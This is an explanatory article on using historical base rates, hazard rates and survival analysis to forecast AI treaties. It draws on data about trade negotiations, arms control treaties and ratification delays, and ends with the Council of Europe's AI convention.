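# Base rates for treaties, laws, voluntary codes and moratoria in forecasting AI policy

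## What is a base rate for a policy outcome, and how is it worked out?

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases, before anyone considers what is special about the present one. Doctors use base rates when they ask how often patients of a certain age and history develop an illness, and political forecasters use them for wars, elections and treaties. In AI policy, the outcomes of interest are mainly treaties, statutes, voluntary promises by companies, and moratoria (suspensions of an activity presented as temporary). AI has a short record on most of these, so forecasters use the longer records of other fields, such as trade and arms control.

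Consider one question: will an AI treaty bind the United States and China by the end of 2030? Recent news offers some encouragement. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent recounted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). However, neither step is a treaty, and in the same interview Bessent argued that American laboratories must keep their lead over China. One reader could take these reports as grounds for a forecast of 5% and another for 50%. Past frequencies give both readers the same starting number, which each can then move up or down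 for stated reasons. (For comparison, one crowd forecast on a similar question, in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, was 16% for 2030.)

Much of the work in finding a base rate is deciding which past events to group together. Some may object that no earlier event resembles a US–China AI treaty closely enough to count. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that many people doubt whether unique events can have probabilities at all, while others reply that every event is unique in some way and that the answer depends on which cases one groups together.

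### Reference class and denominator

The reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster chooses as comparable. The denominator is every case in that set that could have had the outcome, including failed attempts.

Different reference classes give different base rates for the same question. In *Base Rates and Reference Classes*, Steinhardt (2021) considered in November 2021 whether Joe Biden would still be president three years later. Presidents had completed 49 of 58 terms, or 84%. Excluding the five presidents who left office in fewer than the 288 days Biden had already served raised the figure to 92%. Mortality tables for a man of 78 gave about 85%. These answers are reassuringly close, but forecasters can also choose a class to get the answer they want. Steinhardt cites an article that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance of winning in 2016 because no one had ever won from the class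 of media-friendly candidates who "could never be president", a definition that assumes the conclusion. Steinhardt recommends preferring simple classes or averaging over several.

The denominator can matter even more than the class. Rao (2026), in *Revenge of the Experts*, points out that the yearly rate of war among all pairs of countries is close to zero, because most pairs have nothing to fight about. But 17% of international crises since 1945 reached full-scale war. Both figures are correct, but only the second is useful to someone watching troops gather on a border.

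For treaties, the difficulty is deciding what counts as an attempt. Konken (2021), in *Choosing not to conclude*, counted every attempt by the United States or Canada to negotiate a preferential trade agreement between 1980 and 2020. An attempt qualified if governments publicly announced that they meant to negotiate and then held at least one formal round. Konken left out ideas that officials merely floated, since nobody can list them all. Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues (2007), in *International Nonregimes*, also want to study subjects on which states never opened talks, such as coral reefs. To keep the list finite, they adopt a "possibility principle", which includes a case without a treaty only if a treaty was possible. Konken's rule will give a higher rate than theirs, because governments that hold a formal round have already shown some interest.

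### Shares and rates over time

Some base rates are shares, calculated by dividing the number of attempts with a given outcome by the number begun. Konken's data contain 68 negotiations, of which 35 produced a ratified agreement, 31 failed and two were still running, so the failure rate is 46%. A forecaster cannot use a share to work out whether success will come by 2030 or by 2050, because it does not include timing.

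For a question with a deadline the forecaster needs a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. The simplest estimate is

r = events ÷ years of exposure

where exposure is the total time that all the cases spent waiting for the event. If twenty negotiations each ran for five years and ten of them concluded at the end of that time, there are 100 years of exposure and r is 0.10 per year.

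The probability that the event happens within t years is then

P = 1 − exp(−rt)

where exp is the exponential function. The formula works by way of the opposite outcome. At a constant rate, the chance that nothing has happened yet shrinks by the same proportion each year, and after t years it has fallen to exp(−rt). Whatever remains is the chance that the event has occurred. Simply multiplying r by t would count some cases twice, and over long periods it would give probabilities above 100%.

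The formula assumes a constant rate, so that a negotiation in its tenth year is as likely to conclude in the next twelve months as one in its first. This assumption is often false. For medical data, *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains that the rate, or hazard, can also rise with time, fall, or rise and then fall.

### An invented example

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that a new negotiation will conclude within four years, and has found ten comparable negotiations (the figures are invented). Six concluded, after 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 6 years. Four are still open, after 5, 7, 8 and 12 years.

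The rate should include open cases, even though nobody knows how long they will take, because the years they have already run count as exposure. With the four open cases included, there are six conclusions in 50 years of exposure, a rate of 0.12 per year, and the probability of a conclusion within four years is P = 1 − exp(−0.12 × 4), or 38%. Without them, exposure falls to 18 years, which raises the rate to 0.33 per year and almost doubles the probability, to 74%.

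An open negotiation is a right-censored case, meaning that it was still running when observation stopped, so only its minimum duration is known. The four open cases add no conclusions, but they add 32 years in which a conclusion could have come and did not. The better figure, 38%, is still rough because it rests on only six events, and a standard 95% interval around it runs from about 16% to 65%.

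A survival curve uses the same data without assuming a constant rate. It shows how the share of cases in which the event has not yet happened changes over time. D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues (2021), in *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data*, build one from ten imaginary hospital patients, and the same steps work for negotiations. Each time a case concludes, the forecaster calculates the fraction of cases still under observation that stayed open, then multiplies it by all the earlier fractions.

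| Years elapsed | Open just before | Concluded | Fraction staying open | Share still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 7/9 | 70% |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 60% |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 50% |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 37.5% |

The case last seen open at five years counts in the denominator until then and drops out afterwards, so only four cases remain just before year six. The median duration is four years, the point at which half the cases are still open. For the six concluded negotiations alone, the median would be two and a half years.

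The curve also falls steeply at first and then flattens, which suggests that the constant-rate assumption fits badly. In the first four years of negotiation there were five conclusions in 32 years of exposure, or 0.16 per year. After that there was one in 18 years, or 0.06 per year. At these rates, a new negotiation has about a 46% chance of concluding within four years, while one that has already lasted four years has only about a 20% chance of concluding in the next four. The second estimate rests on a single event, so a careful forecaster would not rely on it heavily, but the fall in the rate matters when forecasting talks that are already old.

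All of this assumes what Clark and colleagues call noninformative censoring, which means that cases that drop out of observation are as likely to have the event later as cases that stay in. The assumption holds for talks that are still open only because the study period ended, but not for talks that the parties have quietly abandoned, and governments seldom announce that they have given up. Konken therefore coded a negotiation as failed if the parties had not met for 18 months and had no recorded plan to meet in the following 12 months. Almost no successful negotiation in the data went more than 18 months between rounds. Canada and the European Free Trade Association were an exception, pausing their talks from 2000 to 2006 and reaching agreement in 2007.

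### Outcomes that need several steps

A treaty has to pass several stages before it binds anyone. Governments open negotiations. Negotiators settle the text, which is adoption. Each state then gives its formal consent to be bound, usually after domestic approval, and this is ratification. Finally the treaty reaches entry into force, the date from which it legally binds the states that have accepted it. The probability of the whole is the product of the stages:

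P(in force) = P(talks open) × P(adopted, if talks open) × P(ratified, if adopted) × P(in force, if ratified)

Multiplying invented probabilities of 50%, 50%, 80% and 90% for the four stages gives the treaty an 18% chance of success, even though each stage is at least 50% likely to succeed.

Each factor must be conditional, measured only among cases that passed the previous stage, because the stages influence one another. Konken found that when trade agreements fail, they do so during negotiation and hardly ever at ratification, and suggests that governments stop early when they expect their legislatures to refuse. A high ratification rate among adopted treaties is therefore partly a result of earlier filtering, and would be misleading if applied to a treaty that nobody has yet negotiated. Konken's success rate covers only negotiations that reached a first formal round, so a forecaster using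 it for an AI treaty must multiply it by the chance that formal talks open at all.

Deadlines complicate the multiplication further, because all the stages must finish in time. If adoption takes three years and ratification another two, each stage fits within a four-year window, but the treaty takes five years and misses it. A forecast for a specific date needs either the measured time from start to finish or the sum of the stages' durations. Multiplying the shares that eventually succeed at each stage gives the chance of a treaty at some point, which is higher than the chance of a treaty by 2030.

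### Outcomes that have never happened

Some reference classes contain no success. Dividing zero by the number of attempts gives a probability of zero, which is too confident after a handful of trials. The usual remedy is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of success at the next trial as

(successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)

After ten failed attempts and no successes, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next attempt a 1/12, or about 8%, chance of success. The rule follows from assuming that, before any evidence, every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. In effect, it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

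The rule's weak point is the imaginary success. With no trials, the rule gives 50%, so in Steinhardt's example the first American president would have had an even chance of resigning. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) identifies a second problem. When the record is a stretch of time with no natural trials, the result depends on how long a trial is taken to be. If a region has had no earthquake for ten years and a trial is a decade, the rule gives a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade. If a trial is a year, the same evidence gives 48%.

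Their correction gives the same answer whatever unit of time is used. After T years without an event, the chance of at least one in the next t years is t ÷ (T + t), which for the earthquake is 50% however the decade is divided. But the formula still counts an imaginary success, and Sevilla and Erdil warn that its result is too high when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. An AI treaty between rival powers seems to fit that description, so the result is better treated as an upper limit than as an estimate.

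### Three recurring faults

Three faults are common in base rates for policy: choosing cases because they succeeded, starting the count at an arbitrary date, and pooling periods that had different rates.

Selection on success is the bias that comes from studying only cases that reached the outcome. Treaties leave texts and signature dates, while failed talks may leave no record. Dimitrov and colleagues complain that most research on how international institutions arise covers only the ones that did, and Konken makes the same criticism of work on trade agreements. A forecaster who looks only at concluded treaties will see a success rate of 100% and underestimate how long negotiations can last. In Konken's data, failed negotiations lasted 37 months on average, compared with 22 for the rest.

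An arbitrary starting date distorts the estimate most when the event has never happened. In December 2026, about four years (t) remain until the end of 2030. For a binding US–China AI treaty, the formula t ÷ (T + t) gives a 57% chance by then if T is counted from late 2023, when governments held their first summit on AI safety. Counting from ten years back gives 29%, and counting from 1956, when the Dartmouth workshop founded the field, gives 5%. The possibility principle helps a little, since a treaty was hardly possible in 1956, but it does not settle whether to count from 2016 or 2023. A forecaster can at least report the answer for more than one date.

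Forecasters can also overestimate the base rate by starting the record at the first success. Sevilla and Erdil advise leaving that success out of the count, because a period that starts there is certain to include it. Three treaties in thirty years imply a 39% chance of another within four years if the forecaster chose the thirty-year period in advance, but 31% if the period starts with the first treaty.

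A base rate pooled over a long period can hide a change in the rate. Canada succeeded in 16 of 32 trade negotiations over the whole period, or 50%. But Konken's counts by prime minister show that 7 of 9 (78%) succeeded under the three leaders who held office from 1984 to 2006, and 9 of 23 (39%) under the two who followed. Konken's explanation is that leaders who already had many agreements lost less by walking away from one more. The later rate is the better starting point for a forecast about the coming years, although it rests on only 23 cases and two governments.

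## How long does it take to negotiate a treaty?

When two governments succeed in negotiating a treaty, they usually take about two years. Talks open to most of the world's governments usually take more than three years, and some never produce a treaty. Most of the evidence comes from trade agreements, because governments make many of them and announce when talks begin and end.

### Trade agreements

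Moser and Rose (2012), in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, measured how long it took to negotiate 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. They searched news reports and press releases for the dates when governments announced that talks would begin and that they had reached a deal. The average gap was 28 months.

Lechner and Wüthrich (2016), in *Seal the Deal?*, studied 198 trade negotiations since 1990. They measured each negotiation up to the signing ceremony, which can come weeks or months after the parties reach a deal. The median was about 645 days, or 21 months. India and Sri Lanka took 26 days, while Australia and South Korea took almost 14 years. A few very long negotiations raise the average, so the median is a better guide to a typical case.

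Both studies cover only agreements that governments eventually signed, so they don't show how often talks fail. In Konken's record of American and Canadian attempts, 46% failed. The failed attempts had 9.7 parties on average, compared with 3.4 for the others. The failure rate also seems to depend on the subject. Konken and Lee (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Failed Economic Negotiations?*, found that 39 of 124 American and Canadian attempts at a bilateral investment treaty failed (31%), compared with about half of attempts at a trade agreement. They had expected such a gap because investment treaties cover fewer issues.

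The length of a negotiation is a poor guide to whether it will succeed. Konken describes talks between Canada and South Korea that succeeded after 103 months. Canada's talks with four Central American countries ran for 113 months before Canada gave up and turned to a separate agreement with one of them, Honduras.

### Why some talks take longer

Moser and Rose used a Cox model, a standard method for finding out what speeds up or delays an event. The model starts from a baseline hazard rate and lets it vary freely as the talks grow older. It then estimates the factor by which each feature of a negotiation multiplies that rate:

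hazard = baseline hazard × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a feature, such as the number of parties, and each β is its estimated coefficient. A negative coefficient means slower talks.

The coefficient on the natural logarithm of the number of parties is −0.642. Doubling the parties adds 0.693 to the logarithm, so it multiplies the hazard by exp(−0.642 × 0.693), or about 0.64. Talks among eight countries are therefore about 36% less likely to conclude in the next month than similar talks of the same age among four. The coefficient for talks that span more than one region is −0.687, which multiplies the hazard by about 0.50. The standard errors give fairly wide ranges for both multipliers, from 0.54 to 0.77 for doubling the parties and from 0.33 to 0.77 for spanning regions.

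Halving the hazard has a large effect on the waiting time, though it does not always double it. If half of the talks within one region have concluded after two years, the model implies that only about 30% of otherwise similar talks across regions will have done so. In a version of the model that separates two-party talks from larger ones, two-party talks concluded at 2.8 times the rate. Richer countries and those more open to trade also finished sooner. How much the partners already exported to one another made no measurable difference.

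Mölders (2015), in *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation*, found that deeper agreements take longer to negotiate, as do those in which governments face more political constraints at home. Lechner and Wüthrich measured how far each agreement went beyond what its members had already accepted in earlier ones. They found that democracies were generally faster than other governments, but became reluctant once an agreement required new concessions on about 19% or more of its possible provisions.

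Such findings can be fragile. In the 2016 draft, Lechner and Wüthrich found that the distance between the parties' opening positions affected whether talks began but not how long they lasted. In later work on the same 198 negotiations, they found that a greater distance made talks longer.

Governments may also bargain harder over agreements that they expect to last. Fearon argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that because both sides will live with the terms for longer, each has more reason to hold out for a better deal. Bearce and colleagues tested this idea in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2015), using a random sample of agreements on different subjects. Agreements with no time limit had taken twice as long to negotiate as those with a time limit or a short expected life. Some of that gap could arise because governments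 prefer time limits for subjects that are easier to settle.

There is less evidence on treaties outside economics. Gilligan and Simonelli (2006), in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, complained that scholars knew very little about how governments bargain over such agreements. They assembled a dataset of 170 agreements, recording how long each negotiation lasted, who made the first proposal and how many states took part. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, analysed 168 agreements and found that when an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, talks on security took longer and talks on other subjects took less time. This correlation doesn't show whether organisations slow security talks down or step in when governments are already far apart.

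### The global trade rounds

The longest consistent series on many-party talks comes from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO). Governments completed eight rounds of global trade talks between 1947 and 1994. Moser and Rose list how long each round took, and VoxEU's summary of the same research, *Why do trade negotiations take so long*, contains a second list from another source.

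| Round | Start | Participants | Months (Moser and Rose) | Months (VoxEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | 1947 | 23 | 6 | 8 |
| Annecy | 1949 | 13 | 4 | 8 |
| Torquay | 1950 | 38 | 7 | 8 |
| Geneva II | 1955 | 26 | 16 | 16 |
| Dillon | 1960 | 26 | 22 | 10 |
| Kennedy | 1964 | 62 | 37 | 42 |
| Tokyo | 1973 | 102 | 74 | 74 |
| Uruguay | 1986 | 123 | 91 | 91 |

Moser and Rose attribute the growing length of the rounds to the growing number of participants, but that is probably only part of the cause. The Uruguay Round had about twice as many participants as the Kennedy Round. If the estimate from regional agreements held for global ones, and the hazard were constant, the Uruguay Round would have taken about 57 months, but it took 91. Its agenda was also much wider, since the early rounds dealt mainly with tariffs and it also covered services and intellectual property. Eight rounds are too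 few to separate the effect of more participants from that of a wider agenda.

### When the clock starts

The two lists differ most on the Dillon Round, which starts in 1960 in both but lasts 22 months in one and 10 in the other. The gap can be far larger for arms control treaties. In the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Their negotiators settled the text on 25 July 1963, but how long they took depends on which event counts as the start.

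| Start of the clock | Time to the agreed text |
|---|---|
| April 1954: Indian Prime Minister Nehru calls for a halt to testing | 9 years 4 months |
| October 1958: the three powers open test-ban talks in Geneva | 4 years 9 months |
| 10 June 1963: President Kennedy announces new talks in Moscow | 45 days |
| 15 July 1963: the Moscow talks open | 10 days |

Moser and Rose's rule, which counts from the date governments announce talks, would give 45 days for the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. That figure is a poor guide to how quickly rival powers can agree, because the Moscow negotiators had years of earlier drafts to work from and set aside underground tests, where a dispute over inspections had blocked a complete ban.

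Long preparation seems to be normal for arms control treaties. Bennett (2025), in *Evolution of Treaties*, interviewed 21 negotiators and other experts and reviewed ten such treaties. Most took decades to develop, and most involved a great deal of technical and legal work before negotiations officially began. Governments and experts prepare proposals, then wait for political conditions in which rivals are willing to agree. Bennett chose the ten treaties partly for wide ratification and good compliance, so the review provides little evidence about proposals that never became treaties.

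The starting date should therefore match the forecasting question. Durations measured from the start of formal talks are suitable if the talks have already begun. If they haven't, these durations leave out the time before talks begin, which may be the longest part of the wait.

### Talks that stalled

A list of completed trade rounds ends with the Uruguay Round, which took 91 months, and leaves out the Doha Round, which WTO members launched in November 2001. By 2012 the Doha Round had 153 participants and had run for more than 123 months. Members settled a few parts, including an agreement on customs procedures in 2013. In December 2015 they could not agree whether to continue the round, and they have never concluded it.

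Talks on a treaty against plastic pollution began in 2022 with a two-year timeline and are still open (CNA, *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March*, 2026). The session in Busan that was meant to finish the work adjourned in December 2024 (PINA, *Plastic pollution treaty negotiations adjourn in Busan, to resume next year*, 2024), and another in Geneva ended in August 2025 with no deal (PINA, *Historic missed opportunity, plastic treaty talks end in Geneva with no deal*, 2025). The main dispute is over limits on production. About 100 countries want the treaty to address growth in production, while the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit (KSL, *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*, 2026). Talks resume in Nairobi in March 2027, and a deal there would come five years after the UN Environment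 Assembly voted to negotiate.

Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, have made even less formal progress. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. In November 2026 its 128 parties failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, 2026). But the convention works by consensus, so a single party can block a decision, and the United States and Russia opposed the mandate, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*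 (2026). The parties settled for a weaker task, "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might impose no legal obligations, according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

The parties first discussed autonomous weapons in 2014 and decided in December 2016 to set up a formal group of experts. Ten years later they have not begun to negotiate a binding treaty. A dataset like Konken's, which counts only attempts with a formal round of negotiations, would leave this one out.

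Negotiations on the WHO Pandemic Agreement recently succeeded after 41 months. Members of the World Health Organization decided in December 2021 to negotiate it, aimed to finish by May 2024, and adopted the text in May 2025. To reach agreement, they left one of the hardest subjects, the sharing of pathogen samples and of the vaccines and other benefits that come from them, to a separate annex, and agreed that governments could not sign until members had adopted that annex. Both the pandemic and the plastics talks overran their official deadlines, which suggests that a forecaster should not treat such a deadline as a likely finishing date.

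### Are governments making fewer treaties?

Negotiating time depends on the kind of treaty. Governments concluded five global trade rounds between 1947 and 1962, three in the next 32 years, and none since 1994. Smaller agreements multiplied over the same period. According to Konken and Lee, there were more than 1,000 preferential trade agreements and 2,340 bilateral investment treaties by September 2020. Moser and Rose suggest that regional agreements appeal partly because governments can finish them.

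Governments still conclude some very large treaties outside trade. Besides the pandemic agreement, they adopted the High Seas Treaty in 2023 and a UN convention on cybercrime in 2024. The counts are also hard to compare, because one late trade round covered far more subjects than several early ones. A falling number of treaties could mean that governments attempt fewer, that more attempts fail, or that each attempt takes longer. Only the last two matter for a forecast about talks already under way.

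Negotiating in smaller groups can avoid these delays, but it leaves out countries whose participation may matter. O'Brien and Gowan (2012), in *What Makes International Agreements Work*, found that exclusive clubs can be especially effective in a crisis, as the G20 group of large economies was during the financial crisis. When every country takes part, the need to accommodate so many governments can weaken or paralyse the bargaining. They also argue that some problems need nearly every country to participate. If only some countries cut emissions, for example, polluting production can move to the others. The Council of Europe's AI convention took about two years to negotiate, with fewer than sixty governments taking part.

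### Ranges for a forecast

For two-party talks, Konken's figures give a starting point that includes failures. The 68 negotiations lasted 28.6 months on average, which makes about 162 years of exposure. In that time 35 succeeded and 31 failed, so the success rate (s) was 0.22 per year and the failure rate (f) was 0.19. Talks that have failed can no longer succeed, so the formula for a single event needs an adjustment:

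P(agreement within t years) = s ÷ (s + f) × [1 − exp(−(s + f)t)]

This gives about a 30% chance of agreement within two years of the start and 43% within four, levelling off at 53%. The true two-party figures are probably a little higher, because 22 of the 68 negotiations had more than two parties and larger groups fail more often. A reasonable range for a broad two-party agreement is 40–50% within four years. Talks that succeed will most likely take one and a half to two and a half years. A narrow agreement should do better, as investment treaties did. An agreement between military rivals could do much worse, since almost none of these cases put either side's security at risk.

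There is no comparable dataset of attempts to negotiate treaties among most of the world's governments. The eight cases below each had more than sixty participants. Each duration runs from when governments launched the talks or decided to hold them. A plus sign means the talks had not produced a treaty by the end of the time shown.

| Talks | Start | Latest position | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy Round | May 1964 | Concluded June 1967 | 37 |
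| Tokyo Round | September 1973 | Concluded November 1979 | 74 |
| Uruguay Round | September 1986 | Concluded April 1994 | 91 |
| Doha Round | November 2001 | Deadlocked December 2015 | 169+ |
| Autonomous weapons | December 2016 | No treaty mandate, November 2026 | 119+ |
| High Seas Treaty | December 2017 | Adopted June 2023 | 66 |
| Pandemic agreement | December 2021 | Adopted May 2025 | 41 |
| Plastics treaty | March 2022 | Open, December 2026 | 57+ |

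Only two of the eight had concluded within four years. A survival curve gives about a 40% chance of an agreed text within six years and 70% within eight, with a median of 74 months. Excluding the autonomous weapons talks, because treaty negotiations never began, raises the four-year figure from 25% to 29% and leaves the median unchanged. The eight are well-known cases, not a random sample, and the curve rests on only five concluded negotiations. A cautious starting range for a new many-party negotiation is therefore a 15–35% chance of an agreed text within four years, with a central estimate of six years to reach one.

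## How long until a signed treaty takes effect?

A treaty that needs a set number of ratifications often takes effect two to six years after negotiators agree on the text. If particular countries must ratify a treaty, any one of them can delay it indefinitely.

### From agreed text to binding law

After adoption, governments sign the text, but for most large treaties a signature does not yet bind them. *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain* (Korula, 1992) explains that a state that has signed must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose but need not yet carry out its terms. After winning domestic approval, often through a vote in parliament, the government sends a document of ratification to the depositary, the state or organisation that keeps the treaty. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary for more than 500 treaties, according to the United Nations' *Final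 Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003). Once enough documents have arrived, a waiting period begins, and the treaty enters into force when that period ends.

Not every treaty goes through all these steps. Korula reports that more than two-thirds of registered treaties did not provide for ratification, and many of those took effect on signature.

Where ratification is required, signatures are a poor guide to how soon it will come. In *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, Elsig and Milewicz studied 52 global treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005. Countries that played a larger part in the negotiations were more likely to sign, but not necessarily to ratify, because diplomats influence the decision to sign while domestic politics influences ratification. In the three months after 11 September 2001, signatures to a convention against terrorist financing rose from 42 to 131, but many of the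 states that signed then took a long time to ratify.

### The entry threshold

The High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life outside national waters, required ratification by any 60 states, followed by a 120-day wait. It was due to take effect in January 2026, according to IISD's *With 60 Ratifications, BBNJ Agreement to Enter into Force in January 2026* (2025).

| Step | Date | Months since adoption |
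|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 19 June 2023 | 0 |
| Opening for signature | 20 September 2023 | 3 |
| First ratification (Palau) | 22 January 2024 | 7 |
| 60th ratification | 19 September 2025 | 27 |
| Entry into force | 17 January 2026 | 31 |

The treaty needed only 60 ratifications to take effect, and 145 parties had signed by the time it reached that number, so it didn't have to wait for the slower ones. A treaty that requires ratification by specific states can't take effect until the last of them ratifies.

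A rule that every named state must ratify is far harder to satisfy than one that accepts a set number of ratifications from any signatories, even when the named states are willing. Suppose a treaty names 44 states, each with an independent 90% chance of ratifying within ten years. The chance that all 44 ratify is 0.9⁴⁴, or about 1%. If any 60 of 145 signatories are enough, and each has only a 50% chance, the treaty has about a 98% chance of reaching its threshold. In reality the decisions are not independent, since governments often wait for their rivals, but the difference remains large.

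Some treaties take effect only when the states that have joined account for a set share of an activity. The agreement that created an international copper study group needed states with 80% of the copper trade, and a similar one for jute needed 60%. Diallo (2014) argues in *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds* that negotiators accept such demanding rules because they don't want to be bound while important competitors stay free. In Diallo's sample of 74 treaties, only one of the 21 on human rights required particular states or groups of states to ratify. A country gains little by staying outside a human rights treaty while others join, so these treaties have less need for such a rule.

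### The test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would ban all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests that the 1963 treaty allowed. Talks began in January 1994, and the UN General Assembly adopted the text less than three years later, on 10 September 1996 (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later*, 2026). The treaty is still not in force thirty years after its adoption.

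In July 2026 Tonga became the 179th state to ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, according to CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). But the treaty cannot take effect until all 44 states that had nuclear power or research reactors at the time of the negotiations ratify it, and nine have not. Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* lists China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States, which have signed, and India, North Korea and Pakistan, which have not. Russia had ratified but reversed its decision in November 2023, so the treaty is now further from the 44 ratifications it needs than it was three years ago.

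Sevilla and Erdil's formula for events that have never happened, t ÷ (T + t), gives the treaty a 12% chance of taking effect by the end of 2030. This is probably much too high, because nine governments would all have to ratify in time.

A treaty with a low threshold can take effect without the countries that matter most. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 2017, needed ratification by any 50 states and took effect in January 2021. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) compares it with four older treaties, including the test ban, at the same age. From about three and a half years after opening, it had fewer ratifications than any of them. No state with nuclear weapons has joined. A forecast about an AI treaty therefore has to specify whether the treaty must bind particular countries or only take effect.

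### How long ratification takes

Korula studied 61 environmental treaties adopted after 1972 and in effect by 1992. For each of 31 European parties, Korula measured the time from a treaty's adoption until it bound that party. The average was 4.2 years, with party averages ranging from 3.0 to 6.5. Treaties on the atmosphere took 2.5 years and those on river and marine pollution 5.2. Korula also cites an earlier study by Spector, which found an average of 5.8 years for 33 global environmental agreements.

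Korula expected ratification times to differ between Eastern and Western Europe, because parliaments in the East had mostly approved whatever the government proposed, but found no significant difference. Korula suggests that competing interests within the Eastern bureaucracies caused as much delay as parliaments did in the West.

Both averages leave out the slowest cases, because both samples contain only treaties that took effect. Korula excluded the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, for example, which was not yet in force in 1992. Governments had adopted it in 1982, and it took effect in 1994 (Down To Earth, *BBNJ treaty receives 60 ratifications, will enter into force*, 2025). Korula's average also omits countries that had not yet ratified a given treaty, but it includes countries that joined long after the treaty had taken effect for others. These late joiners make the average too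 long as an estimate of the time to first entry into force.

*Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties* (Onderco and Vignoli, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on arms control, covering 1976 to 2020. Like Moser and Rose, it uses statistical models of duration. States were slower to join treaties with strong legal obligations, and slower when they had a rivalry with another state. They were faster when the wording was precise and when the treaty delegated tasks, such as settling disputes, to a third party. The study found only weak evidence that alliances sped up joining. A strict AI treaty between the United States and China would have both features that slow ratification, strong obligations and rivalry.

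Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Sealed*, found that a treaty's design had less influence. Across 128 arms control agreements, the share of signatories that had not ratified had no significant relationship with the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of compliance and dispute procedures, or whether the agreement had two parties or many. Both this finding and the earlier one can be true, since the earlier one concerns how fast states ratify and this one concerns how many still haven't. Neither suggests that strict verification discourages governments from ratifying.

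### How many treaties never take effect?

None of these studies gives the share of adopted treaties that never enter into force. Korula and Spector excluded such treaties, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues measured the share of signatories that had not ratified a treaty, which is a different quantity. In their data that share was 27% for the Outer Space Treaty, which has been in force since 1967. The treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General would be a suitable denominator, because they include some that never reached their thresholds for entry into force. One is a 1986 convention on treaties made by international organisations, which was still not in force in 2003. A fair count would also have to treat recent treaties as right-censored, not as failures.

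The share of signed treaties that are ratified probably varies a good deal by subject. Konken found that American and Canadian trade agreements hardly ever failed at ratification. But Haftel and Thompson (2013), as summarised by Elsig and Milewicz, found that many bilateral investment treaties around the world remain unratified. Governments were most likely to overlook obstacles to ratification when political systems were unpredictable or the other side's domestic politics were hard to judge.

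### The US Senate

A US president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues call the highest bar among democracies. In 1999 the test-ban treaty received 48 of the 67 votes it needed. The Senate rarely rejects treaties outright, partly because presidents avoid votes they expect to lose. SALT II, a 1979 agreement with the Soviet Union to limit nuclear weapons, never came to a vote. A success rate based only on Senate votes would therefore be too high.

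*Ratification Premium* argues that presidents with a reputation for favouring arms control can still get arms control treaties approved, but they have to make bigger concessions than hawkish presidents do. The concession is usually more defence spending in areas that the treaty does not cover.

Presidents can also avoid the two-thirds rule by making an executive agreement, which binds the country under international law without going to the Senate as a treaty. Most modern US international agreements take this form. A political commitment is weaker because it is not legally binding. The Obama administration chose that form for the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, partly to avoid the Senate, and President Trump later abandoned it. Anyone writing a forecasting question about a US–China "treaty" should specify whether either form counts.

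### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The first binding international treaty on AI is now at the ratification stage. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union. According to the Council of Europe, a committee began studying in 2019 whether such a treaty was feasible. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that the member governments asked a successor committee to draft one in June 2022. The committee finished the text in March 2024, and governments adopted it on 17 May. All 46 members took part in the drafting, along with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States and Japan but not China.

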